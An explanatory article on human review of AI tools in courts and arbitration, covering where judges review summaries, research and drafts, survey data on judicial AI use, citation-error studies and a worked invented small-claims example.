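# Human Review in Judicial AI: Review Points, Corrections and Stated Uncertainty

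## How courts use AI and where judges review it

Judicial AI is artificial intelligence that courts and tribunals use in handling and deciding cases. It transcribes hearings, summarises files, finds statutes and precedents, scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, predicts outcomes, and drafts orders and judgments. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges, defines AI as computer systems that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", often through machine learning.

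Courts that adopt such software generally require a judicial officer to review its output. A judicial officer, or "judge" for short, is anyone with legal authority to decide a case, including magistrates, tribunal members and agency adjudicators. Engineers call this arrangement, in which a person reviews each output before it takes effect, a human in the loop. A review point is a step where the system stops until that person accepts, changes or rejects the output.

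### Court tasks and their distance from the decision

Transcription is the use of AI furthest removed from the judge's decision. It turns a hearing into text, and anyone with the recording can check it. Summarizing is closer to the decision because the software selects which facts the judge will read first. In *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu described how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds the filings in a case into a tool that returns a timeline of events and claims. The same work would take his law clerks 30 minutes to an hour. In a larger case, he might upload all the evidence and ask for any statement that could suggest age discrimination. If the tool misses a statement, he cannot tell from its answer.

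Judges who use AI for legal research may get a list of authorities or something closer to an opinion. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks her tool for the controlling cases on a subject. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also has a tool analyse the parties' pleadings and report whether the law supports them.

Courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release or detain someone. A risk tool uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history to estimate the chance of a later event such as rearrest or failure to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, that most of these tools are older statistical formulas rather than machine learning. The estimate is a probability, so someone has to choose the level that counts as "high risk". That choice is a value judgment about how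 many people to detain needlessly and how many to release wrongly. The judge may also weigh matters outside the score, such as deterrence.

Outcome prediction goes further, since its output ("the claim will succeed") has the same form as the ruling. It is also harder to evaluate than a prediction of rearrest, which either happens or does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure.

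The influence of an AI draft of a ruling depends on when the judge makes up her mind. A judge who reads the draft before deciding starts from the software's answer. Rodriguez, Jessner and Patterson all told Wu that they decide first and then use AI to prepare a draft.

An AI tool's distance from the decision is therefore only a rough guide to its influence. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), argue that Brazil's rules on judicial AI leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. A summary or a search result can settle a case early by omitting a fact or a precedent.

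### How the tools work and how they fail

Most of the newer tools use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can write fluently about almost any legal question, but predicting words doesn't guarantee that the cases it cites exist. One American judge reported that a law clerk had asked an AI tool to write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake.

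Retrieval reduces this problem. The tool searches a database of statutes and judgments and passes the relevant passages to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The answer usually links to its sources, so the judge can open them. The model can still misstate what a real case held. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which retrieval-based tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then, so these figures are a poor estimate of today's error rate.

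A training label is the answer a model should learn to give for an example. For a risk tool, the example is a past defendant and the label is whether police rearrested that person. Training tries many versions of a formula and keeps the one whose predictions differ least from the labels. For a drafting tool, the label could be the final text the judge signed. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of such examples, which makes its later output more like them. Retrieval changes the material given to the model but not the model itself.

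Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, is one possible reason why a human in the loop might miss an error, though a missed error does not prove it. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued filings that contained AI-generated errors, including nonexistent cases and false quotations. Attorneys alerted the judges, who attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Wu's account does not establish whether either judge had read the drafts closely, skimmed them or relied on staff to check them. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a California appellate court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had supplied.

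### An invented small claim

The following case and the court's software are invented. Ruth Penney pays Dunmore Joinery $2,400 for a stone worktop, which the firm fits on 10 January. On 22 January she notices a crack. She files a claim for $1,900, the price another firm quotes for a replacement, and attaches the contract, the quote, photographs and forty pages of text messages. The contract obliges customers to report defects in writing within 14 days of noticing them. Dunmore replies that a hot pan caused the crack and that Penney's letter of complaint, dated 20 February, came too late.

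The software has four review points. At each one, the judge sees the output on one side of the screen and the source pages or recording on the other. She can accept, change or reject the output, and she can give a reason in a box.

| Step | What the system produces | What the judge does | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| File summary | A chronology: fitting on 10 January, crack on 22 January, letter on 20 February | Finds a text message to Dunmore of 25 January with a photograph of the crack, and adds it | Both chronologies; the page of the message; "written notice, in time" |
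| Legal research | A consumer statute and two precedents on notice clauses, with links | Rejects one precedent, which concerns a sale between two companies | The rejected case; "not a consumer sale" |
| Hearing transcript | Dunmore's fitter: "I did go round to look at it" | Accepts it without playing the recording, in which he says "didn't" | "Accepted", with the time |
| Draft judgment | Claim succeeds; award of $1,900; stated confidence 80% | Awards $1,500, because the quote includes $400 for a new sink; rewrites two sentences to soften their tone | Both drafts; "sink not part of the contract"; no reason for the two sentences |

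The judge makes her most important change at the first step, when she corrects the chronology. If she had accepted the original, the software would have drafted from a file in which Penney gave notice 15 days late, and Penney might well have lost. Nobody corrects the transcript error, so the final judgment describes an inspection that never took place.

Her departure from the proposed award is an override. Engineers could turn the log into a correction signal, a record of what a reviewer changed and why, in a form they can use to train or adjust the system. They would have to interpret the log with care, because "Accepted" looks the same whether she compared the transcript with the recording or only clicked a button, and the two softened sentences look like corrected mistakes although nothing in them was wrong.

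### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Northwestern University with Judge Rodriguez as a co-author. The team compiled a list of 1,738 federal judges and randomly sampled 502, about 29% of each group (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges). They emailed the sample a short questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded.

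Of those 112, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most widely used tool was the AI research function in the legal database Westlaw (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30.0% of the 110 judges surveyed said they used AI for legal research, 15.5% for document review, 7.3% for summarising and 5.5% for case timelines. Only five judges (4.5%) said that AI informed their decisions, two (1.8%) that they used it to make decisions, and two that they used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing.

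Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points for these numbers, but it covers only the chance involved in drawing a sample, not the possibility that the 390 judges who did not respond differ from those who did. The true share of the sample that had ever used a listed tool could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the nonrespondents had, to 91%, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to respond, and judges who preferred to keep their use private may have chosen not to. Only six appeals judges took part, too few to represent their group.

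The questionnaire also did not define AI. In answer to a separate question, 51% of respondents said they did not use AI in their work, but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools. Judges also answered on behalf of their staff, though some admitted they did not know their staff's habits. The questionnaire had no question about how judges check what the tools produce, which is its largest gap for the study of human review.

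Other American surveys are weaker guides to how common AI use is among judges. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a National Center for State Courts report in which every participating judge used generative AI, but all of them had been identified as early adopters. Saxena reports that only 10% to 12% of the 135 judges surveyed in San Diego County replied.

AI use appears to be much more common in Brazil's courts. *IA está presente em 6 de cada 10 órgãos públicos* (Agência Brasil, 2026) reports that 94% of judicial bodies used AI in 2025. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports a survey of 1,041 individual judges by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts. In it, 84% said they used AI, and 67.3% of those users drafted with it. That is more than half of all respondents, compared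 with fewer than one in fifty for filed documents in the American sample. The questions differed, so the ratio is not exact, but wording alone would not easily explain so wide a gap.

In the same survey, 97.1% said they always reviewed the output, while only 5.5% systematically disclosed their use of AI. Roberto Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo who built his team's workflow around AI to cope with the volume of cases, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he was not delegating blindly and had always insisted on checking everything. Such self-reports show that judges accept the duty to review, but not how many errors their review catches.

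### What review is for

The most familiar purpose of review is to catch errors before they do harm. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, has written a framework for AI in judges' chambers. Butler summarises it in *Augmenting justice*, written for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. The framework calls for staff or judges to check facts and citations before an output can influence reasoning or orders.

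Review also keeps the decision the judge's own. The law gives authority to a particular person, and if she signed a draft without reading it, the parties would not get her judgment even if the draft were flawless. Schlegel therefore reserves interpretation, credibility assessments and discretion for humans, and he wants "the right human" at each of those points, not just someone in the loop. One judge who responded to the Northwestern survey already worried, when editing the work of human staff, about missing a nuance they would have noticed by doing the work themselves, and expected AI to multiply that risk.

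The remaining purpose, supplying data for improvement, comes from engineering. Each correction is a potential training label, so a court that stores its judges' corrections could use them to improve later drafts.

The goal of catching errors can conflict with the goal of having the judge decide each case herself. The most efficient way to catch errors is to direct her to the outputs most likely to be wrong and let the others pass quickly, but she then decides many cases only by not objecting. Better software makes this conflict worse, because a judge who seldom finds a mistake has less practical reason to read closely, even though she still has the same duty to decide for herself.

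Collecting data also has drawbacks. If Penney's judge must explain every edit, she has a reason to leave small faults alone on a busy day, but without any explanations, engineers cannot tell whether an edit reflects her view of the law or her taste in prose. Once the court fine-tunes the software on her corrections, other judges will receive drafts shaped by her views on matters that the law leaves to each of them. The drafts she receives will resemble her own past rulings, including any mistakes she tends to make, which are the ones she is least likely to notice.

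## Where to place review points in a case

A court that wants judges to review AI output has to choose when they see it. In a decision-first workflow, the judge decides the case and the software then writes the reasons. In a draft-first workflow, the software proposes a decision with reasons, and the judge accepts, changes or rejects it.

A judge's review of a draft depends on whether she has already decided the case. If she has ruled for Ruth Penney, the customer with the cracked worktop, she checks whether the draft explains that ruling well. If she sees a draft in Penney's favour before ruling, she has to decide whether Penney should win with an answer already in front of her. In both workflows, the court can add earlier review points, such as at the file summary or the legal research.

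### The judge decides first: Shenzhen

A court in Shenzhen, China, has used decision-first drafting on a large scale. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) is a case study of this court, which was arguably the first in the world to use a language model systematically to write opinions. In the process Liu and Li describe, the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

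Liu and Li call the pattern typical and expect it to last however much the technology improves, because judges, not machines, are accountable for judgments. Accountability explains why a judge must sign the judgment and why she would want to read it first. It is a weaker reason for her to decide before she sees a draft, since she is just as accountable for a proposal she adopts as for reasons she asks for. American arbitrators already work from software proposals and remain fully responsible for the result. A court with a heavy caseload could do the same without changing who is responsible.

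Liu and Li draw on behavioural research to argue that deciding first may also amplify a judge's errors and biases by reinforcing what she already believes. Suppose Penney's judge overlooks the text message of 25 January and rules that the complaint came too late. The software then gives her a fluent passage on the 14-day notice clause that supports her conclusion. If she had written the reasons herself, she would have had to set out when Penney first complained, and she might have gone back to the messages to check. Liu and Li tested this question in an experiment with real judges and got mixed evidence, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

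The Shenzhen software also contributes before the judge decides. *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, a news feature, describes how it supports case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. The software analyses the facts, picks out the key issues and retrieves similar judgments. During a hearing, it records both parties' statements and flags ambiguities. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, described a complex case in which the software found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. She questioned the parties about them and resolved a long dispute in a single hearing.

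Fu's account makes the tool look useful, but it also means software influenced her questions before she reached what Liu and Li call the initial decision. A review point at the draft comes too late to check that influence. If the software flags an interest rate and misses a doubtful signature, the judge may never ask about the signature, and the draft will contain nothing to remind her.

*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the Shenzhen courts' own count of 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (AsiaNews, 2026) gives a national average of 354 cases per judge in 2024 and mentions local guidelines that bar AI from issuing rulings. According to the president of China's Supreme Court, 23 courts in 11 provinces already use the system.

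These numbers don't measure quality, since they don't count errors, appeals, or drafts that judges changed. With about 250 working days in a year, 744 cases is about three a day, up from two. The software accounts for some of the time saved, as it reportedly cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. A judge could use the saved time for careful review or for a third case each day.

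The figures also don't show how much of the increase came from the software, because the courts compared one year with another and had no group of judges working without it. The baseline is also uncertain. A rise of 249 cases per judge, to 744, implies 495 in 2024, but the news feature gives a usual load of nearly 600 a year, which would make the rise about a quarter. The same feature reports that from July to September 2024, just after the launch, the courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the number per judge rose by 48.5%. If both percentages cover the same courts and months, some of the gain per judge came from having about 12% fewer judges to share the work.

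A randomised trial in Pakistan is much better evidence on how a drafting tool affects a court's output. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani judgments and statutes, and training in its use. Another received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course. Districts with more judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Only some of the judges in such a district had the tool, so the gain per user was presumably larger.

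Appeals fell slightly in those districts, and measures of writing quality rose slightly. Appeals are a rough test of quality because many losing parties can't afford to appeal, but the Shenzhen figures include no comparable check.

The groups in the trial differed in both access and training, so the trial does not show whether judges should decide first. It does suggest that training can shift AI use toward tasks that are easier to review. Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for generating whole texts and for open-ended legal questions, where Mehmood and colleagues consider answers harder to verify. A clearer version of a judge's own paragraph is easier for her to review because she already knows what it should say.

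### The software proposes first: the AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a neutral person, rather than a court, decide their dispute in private. The arbitrator's decision is called an award. In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, announced a draft-first system called the AI Arbitrator. It planned to start that November with construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

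Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), both parties must consent to a "preliminary decision" by AI software. A human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises that decision.

The American Arbitration Association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) states that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. (The ICDR is the association's international division.) This training should make the drafts resemble what the association's arbitrators have usually decided, which is useful in a routine payment dispute but less so when a contract contains an unusual clause or the earlier awards shared a mistake.

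The rules and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page for prospective users, together give this sequence:

1. The claimant describes the dispute and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the procedure and answer.
2. The parties file their arguments and evidence in turn, with ten business days for each round. The software and the arbitrator consider only what these submissions contain.
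3. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on that for the arbitrator.
4. The software prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator reviews and edits.
5. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback on the analyses.
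6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs the final version.

The parties' check in step 3 can catch omissions that a judge or arbitrator might miss, because the parties lived through the dispute and have a strong interest in noticing what is missing from their side. Penney, for example, would be the person most likely to notice that a chronology left out her message of 25 January. A party has no such interest in correcting a mistake that helps it, but the other side also comments on the account of the whole case. The check works less well for people who don't understand which facts matter legally.

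The parties never see the analyses of the issues or the draft award. If the software summarises a contract correctly but misreads what the contract requires, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is issued. The parties then have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not reopen the decision on the claims. There is a case for keeping the draft private, because a losing party who could compare it with the final award might challenge every change, and an arbitrator who expected such challenges might make fewer changes.

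The arbitrator has three review points before signing. An arbitrator who has edited the issues and commented on the analyses is better prepared to judge a draft award than one who sees only the draft. But by then she has worked within the software's framing of the case for two steps, which may pull her own view towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The award is due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback stage, and the association extends that deadline only in unusual circumstances, so all three reviews normally have to fit into a week.

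The software also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, and the rules give no selection criteria. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the software appoints another. A court that copied this design would do better to assign reviewers by a separate procedure, because software that happened to favour reviewers who rarely edit drafts would weaken the review.

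The association tells users that only the human arbitrator decides the case, although in its rules it calls the software's output a preliminary decision. Whether the human decision is more than a formality depends on what arbitrators do with the drafts. The association's rules, announcement and answers to users include no figure for how often arbitrators change the drafts. Such a figure would help, though a low rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators were not reading them closely.

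All the savings figures are claims by the provider, the American Arbitration Association. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, before the launch, cites "early testing" in which cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its later page for users repeats the time saving and puts the cost saving at 35–45%. Neither page gives the number of cases or explains how the association chose the ordinary arbitrations for comparison.

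### Correcting the conclusion before the draft: JUSTICE

The arbitrator's middle review points rest on the idea that correcting an intermediate conclusion improves everything the software writes from it. An experiment on Chinese criminal judgments gives some support to that idea. Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, split the writing of a judgment into three tasks:

- **Search.** A retrieval model finds articles of the criminal law that may apply, along with the most similar past case.
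- **Pre-judge.** A language model uses this material to predict four items: the charge, the applicable articles, the prison term and the fine.
- **Write.** Another language model writes the full judgment from the facts, the four items, the past case and a template.

The researchers compared the results with real court judgments. To score a prison term, they divided the gap between the generated term and the real one by the longer of the two, then subtracted the result from 1. In one burglary case, the court had imposed six months. A competing method, which wrote the judgment directly from retrieved material, gave ten months and scored 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The pre-judge step in JUSTICE gave seven months and scored 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86.

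On the main test set, JUSTICE averaged 0.709 for prison terms and the competing method averaged 0.677, with both using the same small language model. When Wu and colleagues removed the pre-judge step and passed the retrieved material straight to the writing model, the score dropped to 0.553, below the 0.675 they got with neither retrieval nor a pre-judge step. The writing model may have copied too much from the past case. Giving it relevant material made its prison terms less accurate unless another step first turned that material into a definite conclusion.

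A judge can also read a four-item conclusion in seconds. To estimate how much a judge's corrections might help, the researchers replaced the model's four items with the true ones from the court's judgment and had the writing model produce the final text. The text improved, particularly on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. They concluded that the intermediate conclusion is an effective checkpoint where a human expert could step in.

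That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which simulated a perfect correction without testing a reviewer. The results can't show how many wrong items a judge would notice, how long she would need, or how often she would replace a right item with a wrong one. "True" here also means only what one court decided, and another judge might reasonably have chosen a term of seven months instead of six.

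Some of the possible gain was also automatic, because the accuracy scores depend on the charge, the articles, the term and the fine, and the researchers had supplied all four. They also did not compare this correction with a correction of the finished draft. A court would need that comparison before adding a review point in the middle.

The experiment is still useful as an estimate of the most that such a review point could achieve with this software. It also models decision-first work, in which a judge enters the charge and sentence and the software writes the reasons. The difference is that a judge's entries can be wrong, while the researchers used the true items.

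### How many review points are worth having

Some arithmetic helps show when extra review points are worthwhile. A hypothetical process has five stages: file summary, legal research, hearing transcript, analysis of the issues and draft judgment. Each stage is correct 95% of the time, errors at different stages are independent, and a single uncorrected error spoils the judgment.

Without review, the chance of a sound judgment after five stages is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774. About 226 of every 1,000 judgments are flawed, even though each stage is right 95% of the time.

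Suppose a judge reviews every stage, catches 80% of the errors and corrects them properly. The error rate at each stage falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a sound judgment rises to 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. If she reviews only the finished draft but catches 80% of the flawed ones, about 45 of the 226 remain, and 95.5% of judgments are sound. The second figure is slightly higher because it assumes that she repairs every error in a draft once she sees that it is flawed. If she instead had an 80% chance of catching each error separately, both arrangements would give the same result.

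| When the judge reviews | Share she catches | Sound judgments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 774 |
| At all five stages | 80% | 951 |
| Only at the end | 80% | 955 |
| Only at the end | 40% | 864 |
| At all five stages | 40% | 859 |

So the four extra reviews help only if errors are harder to see in the draft than at the stage where they arose. If the final review catches only 40% of flawed drafts, about 136 of the 226 get through and 86% of judgments are sound. Reviewing every stage, and catching 80% of the errors at each, would then prevent about 87 flawed judgments in every 1,000.

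Adding review points can also reduce the number of sound judgments. A judge with 20 minutes for a case can spend them all on the draft, or spend four minutes on each of the five outputs. If splitting her time cuts her catch rate from 80% to 40%, the number of sound judgments falls from 955 to 859.

Early review is therefore best placed at the stages whose errors are hard to see in later text. Penney's case has two, the chronology and the transcript. A draft that lists her letter of 20 February as the first complaint is consistent throughout, and the judge would have to go back through forty pages of messages to find the error. When the judge reviews the chronology, those messages are on the screen beside it. The transcript error is even harder to find later, because the draft describes an ordinary-sounding inspection and only the recording contains the word "didn't".

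Other errors are easier to see at the end. The $400 for a sink stands out when the judge reads what the award is supposed to pay for. She may not need to check a doubtful precedent until the draft relies on it, and checking every case that a search returns would waste her time. But a late correction to the facts can mean redoing the research and the draft.

A court could also add a single early review at its least reliable stage. For example, it could keep the final review, which catches 40% of errors, and add a review of the file summary that catches 80% of the errors there. If every stage is right 95% of the time, the added review raises the number of sound judgments per 1,000 from 864 to 884. If the summary is right only 85% of the time and the other stages stay at 95%, it raises the number from 815 to 874, almost three times the gain for the same effort.

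The order of work affects these catch rates. In a decision-first workflow, the final review is probably worst at catching the judge's own mistakes of fact, because the draft is written to support a decision based on them, so she needs to check the chronology before she decides. In a draft-first workflow, the judge has to test the outcome as well as the reasons in the final review, so she needs more time and a way to get from each finding to the evidence.

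Unlike the invented errors, real ones tend to cluster in cases with long or badly organised files, and a judge who has approved a summary may be less inclined to doubt it when the same facts appear in the draft. The Shenzhen case counts and the arbitration association's savings figures cannot be used to estimate how many errors reviewers catch at each stage. A court could measure this by planting known errors in the summaries and drafts of closed cases and counting how many its judges notice.

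## Rationales that a judge can check

How many errors a judge catches at a review point depends partly on how quickly she can find the evidence for a statement in the draft. A rationale, which consists of the reasons a system gives for an output and the facts and legal sources it relies on, can help her find that evidence.

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, say that the parties, the appeal courts and the public must be able to scrutinise every step in a court's own reasons. They organise their discussion of legal reasoning under issue, rule, application and conclusion, but point out that this scheme has no heading for facts, although much of a trial is about establishing them.

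In a checkable rationale, each factual claim cites a passage in the record, such as a page of a contract or a minute of a recording. Each legal claim cites a provision or a paragraph of a judgment. The rationale also explains how the rule and the facts lead to the conclusion. A list of links at the end is not enough, because the judge can't tell which link supports which claim.

### An invented rationale with one unsupported step

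Suppose the court's software gives this rationale in Ruth Penney's claim against Dunmore Joinery, after the judge has corrected the chronology. The case and the precedent are invented.

| Step | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers must report defects in writing within 14 days of noticing them | Contract, clause 9 |
| 2 | Penney noticed the crack on 22 January | Claim form, page 2 |
| 3 | She sent Dunmore a text message about it on 25 January | Messages, page 17 |
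| 4 | A text message is notice in writing | *Hale v. Orchard Kitchens*, paragraph 12 |
| 5 | Penney gave notice in time | Steps 1 to 4 |
| 6 | Faulty fitting, and not a hot pan, caused the crack | Photograph sent with the message |
| 7 | Dunmore must pay $1,500 | Steps 5 and 6; quote of $1,900, less $400 for a sink |

Step 6 has no support. The photograph is real and shows the crack, but it doesn't show what caused it. A judge can see this gap by opening the photograph, but not by only checking that every step has a source. If nothing else in the file shows the cause, the result depends on which party had to prove it. Linna and Linna warn that a system that decides on weak evidence without applying the burden of proof bypasses a basic rule of procedure.

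The judge can open the other sources to confirm the dates, the wording of the clause and what paragraph 12 says. She cannot tell from the seven steps whether the file contains a fitter's report that the rationale omits, so omissions need their own checks. She also cannot tell whether the software reached its answer through these steps. It might favour Penney because most customers in its training examples won, and it could still write the same rationale.

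A good rationale has to pass separate tests for existence, support and faithfulness. Existence means that the cited source is real, support means that the source backs the claim, and faithfulness means that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. A judge can test existence and support by looking up the source, but testing faithfulness takes experiments on the software.

### Whether the source exists

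Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1.

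If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one false citation about 12% of the time at the lower rate and 49% at the higher. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. All eight models were defaults in the free version of ChatGPT, and the latest dates from late 2025, so these rates do not describe a court's research tool or today's best models. They are still evidence against the assumption that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last.

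Looking up a citation is mechanical work, and a court could give some of it to software. To test this, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had several AI systems look for them using a legal database and the web. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a tool running the model Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. At these rates, GPT-5 would raise roughly 120 false alarms for every 100 errors in the briefs, and Claude Code would raise about 20.

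False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in an ordinary court draft. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error. In a draft with fewer errors, the software would find fewer real errors but have just as many chances to flag a good citation by mistake.

Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free collection of American judgments. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup there failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 detected only 52.8% of the citations to a wrong page, partly because official page numbers are often available only in commercial databases. A court that gives its checking software a complete collection of judgments with page numbers should get better results.

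### Whether the source supports the claim

A citation can name a real case that does not support the claim. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania brief that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must prove about defamatory words, although the judgment does not address that point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should test directly whether the authority supports the proposition in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. For example, a later statute requiring notice by letter might have superseded *Hale* on text messages, but the wording of paragraph 12 would be the same.

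The 2024 Stanford study found errors in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial research tools. These errors included false statements of law and claims that the cited sources did not support. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes them too narrowly, as fabricated citations. A judge who took that description literally might think it enough to check that each cited case exists. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still relies on the Stanford figures. It also mentions a federal court that had just reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

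Software can also help with this check. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misrepresented cases. Many of those cases came from an older experiment in which language models had to state a case's holding from its reference alone and got it wrong in 258 of 300 answers. Subtle overstatements by newer models may be harder to catch. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to factual claims. It assumes that summaries of sworn testimony will contain errors and tries to point the reader to unsupported statements and omissions.

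### Judgments that look right: the Polish exam

An examination in Poland shows how far the appearance of a legal text can differ from its quality. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set of facts in two hours. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the examination under the same time limit, but gave them access to statutes and past rulings that human candidates did not have. The official examiners graded the results out of 100, with a pass mark of 50.

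| Model | Examiners' total | Examiners' score for legal provisions | GPT-4o's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 0 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 0 | 85 |

None of the models scored a point for its use of legal provisions. They cited articles that did not exist, applied real ones to the wrong issue and drew on past rulings that had little to do with the case. GPT-4.1 did best. The examiners found its language correct and its ruling well constructed, but one remarked that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They also found that the model had invented a problem that was not in the facts.

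The last column shows the marks that another model, GPT-4o, gave the judgments in a separate test by Karp and colleagues. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions. A court that screened drafts with such a model would have sent all three to the judge with a high mark.

The examiners knew that software had written the judgments, which may have led them to grade more harshly, and the written test had only one case. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have since come out, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The gap between the examiners' assessments and GPT-4o's is still a good reason to test any automated checker against human experts before a court relies on it.

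The same models did much better on questions with a definite answer in the text. On 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and similar details with about 98% accuracy. Steps 1 to 3 of Penney's rationale are of this type, but steps 4 and 6 resemble the work the models failed at, so a judge with little time would do better to start with those two.

### Selecting the relevant paragraphs: Strasbourg cases

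A model can also produce a rationale by marking the passages it used instead of writing reasons. Engineers call this rationale extraction. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, applied it to 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their model uses the numbered paragraphs of facts in each judgment to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed the state had violated, an easier task than predicting who won.

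The model gives every paragraph a score between 0 and 1, keeps those above 0.5 and makes its prediction from them. Nobody tells it which paragraphs are the right ones. It learns to choose by reducing a total penalty during training, which in the most successful version was:

L = Lₚ + λₛLₛ + λᵣ(Lᵣ + Lₚʳ)

Lₚ is the error in predicting the articles, and the λ values weight the other terms. Lₛ, the sparsity penalty, keeps the selection short. It is the absolute difference between the share of paragraphs selected and a target of 30%, so selecting 10 of 25 paragraphs gives a penalty of |0.30 − 0.40| = 0.10.

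Lᵣ, which the researchers call singularity, penalises the model unless its selected paragraphs predict the articles better than a random selection does. Lₚʳ is the prediction error from the random selection. Without it, the model could avoid the singularity penalty by predicting badly from the random paragraphs. The researchers also tried a penalty for selecting non-adjacent paragraphs, but dropped it because each paragraph of facts makes sense alone.

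To judge the selections, Chalkidis and colleagues compared them with two sets of annotations. The first came from the Court's judgments, where the Court cites particular paragraphs of the facts when it discusses an allegation. A lawyer with experience of Strasbourg cases created the second by marking the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases.

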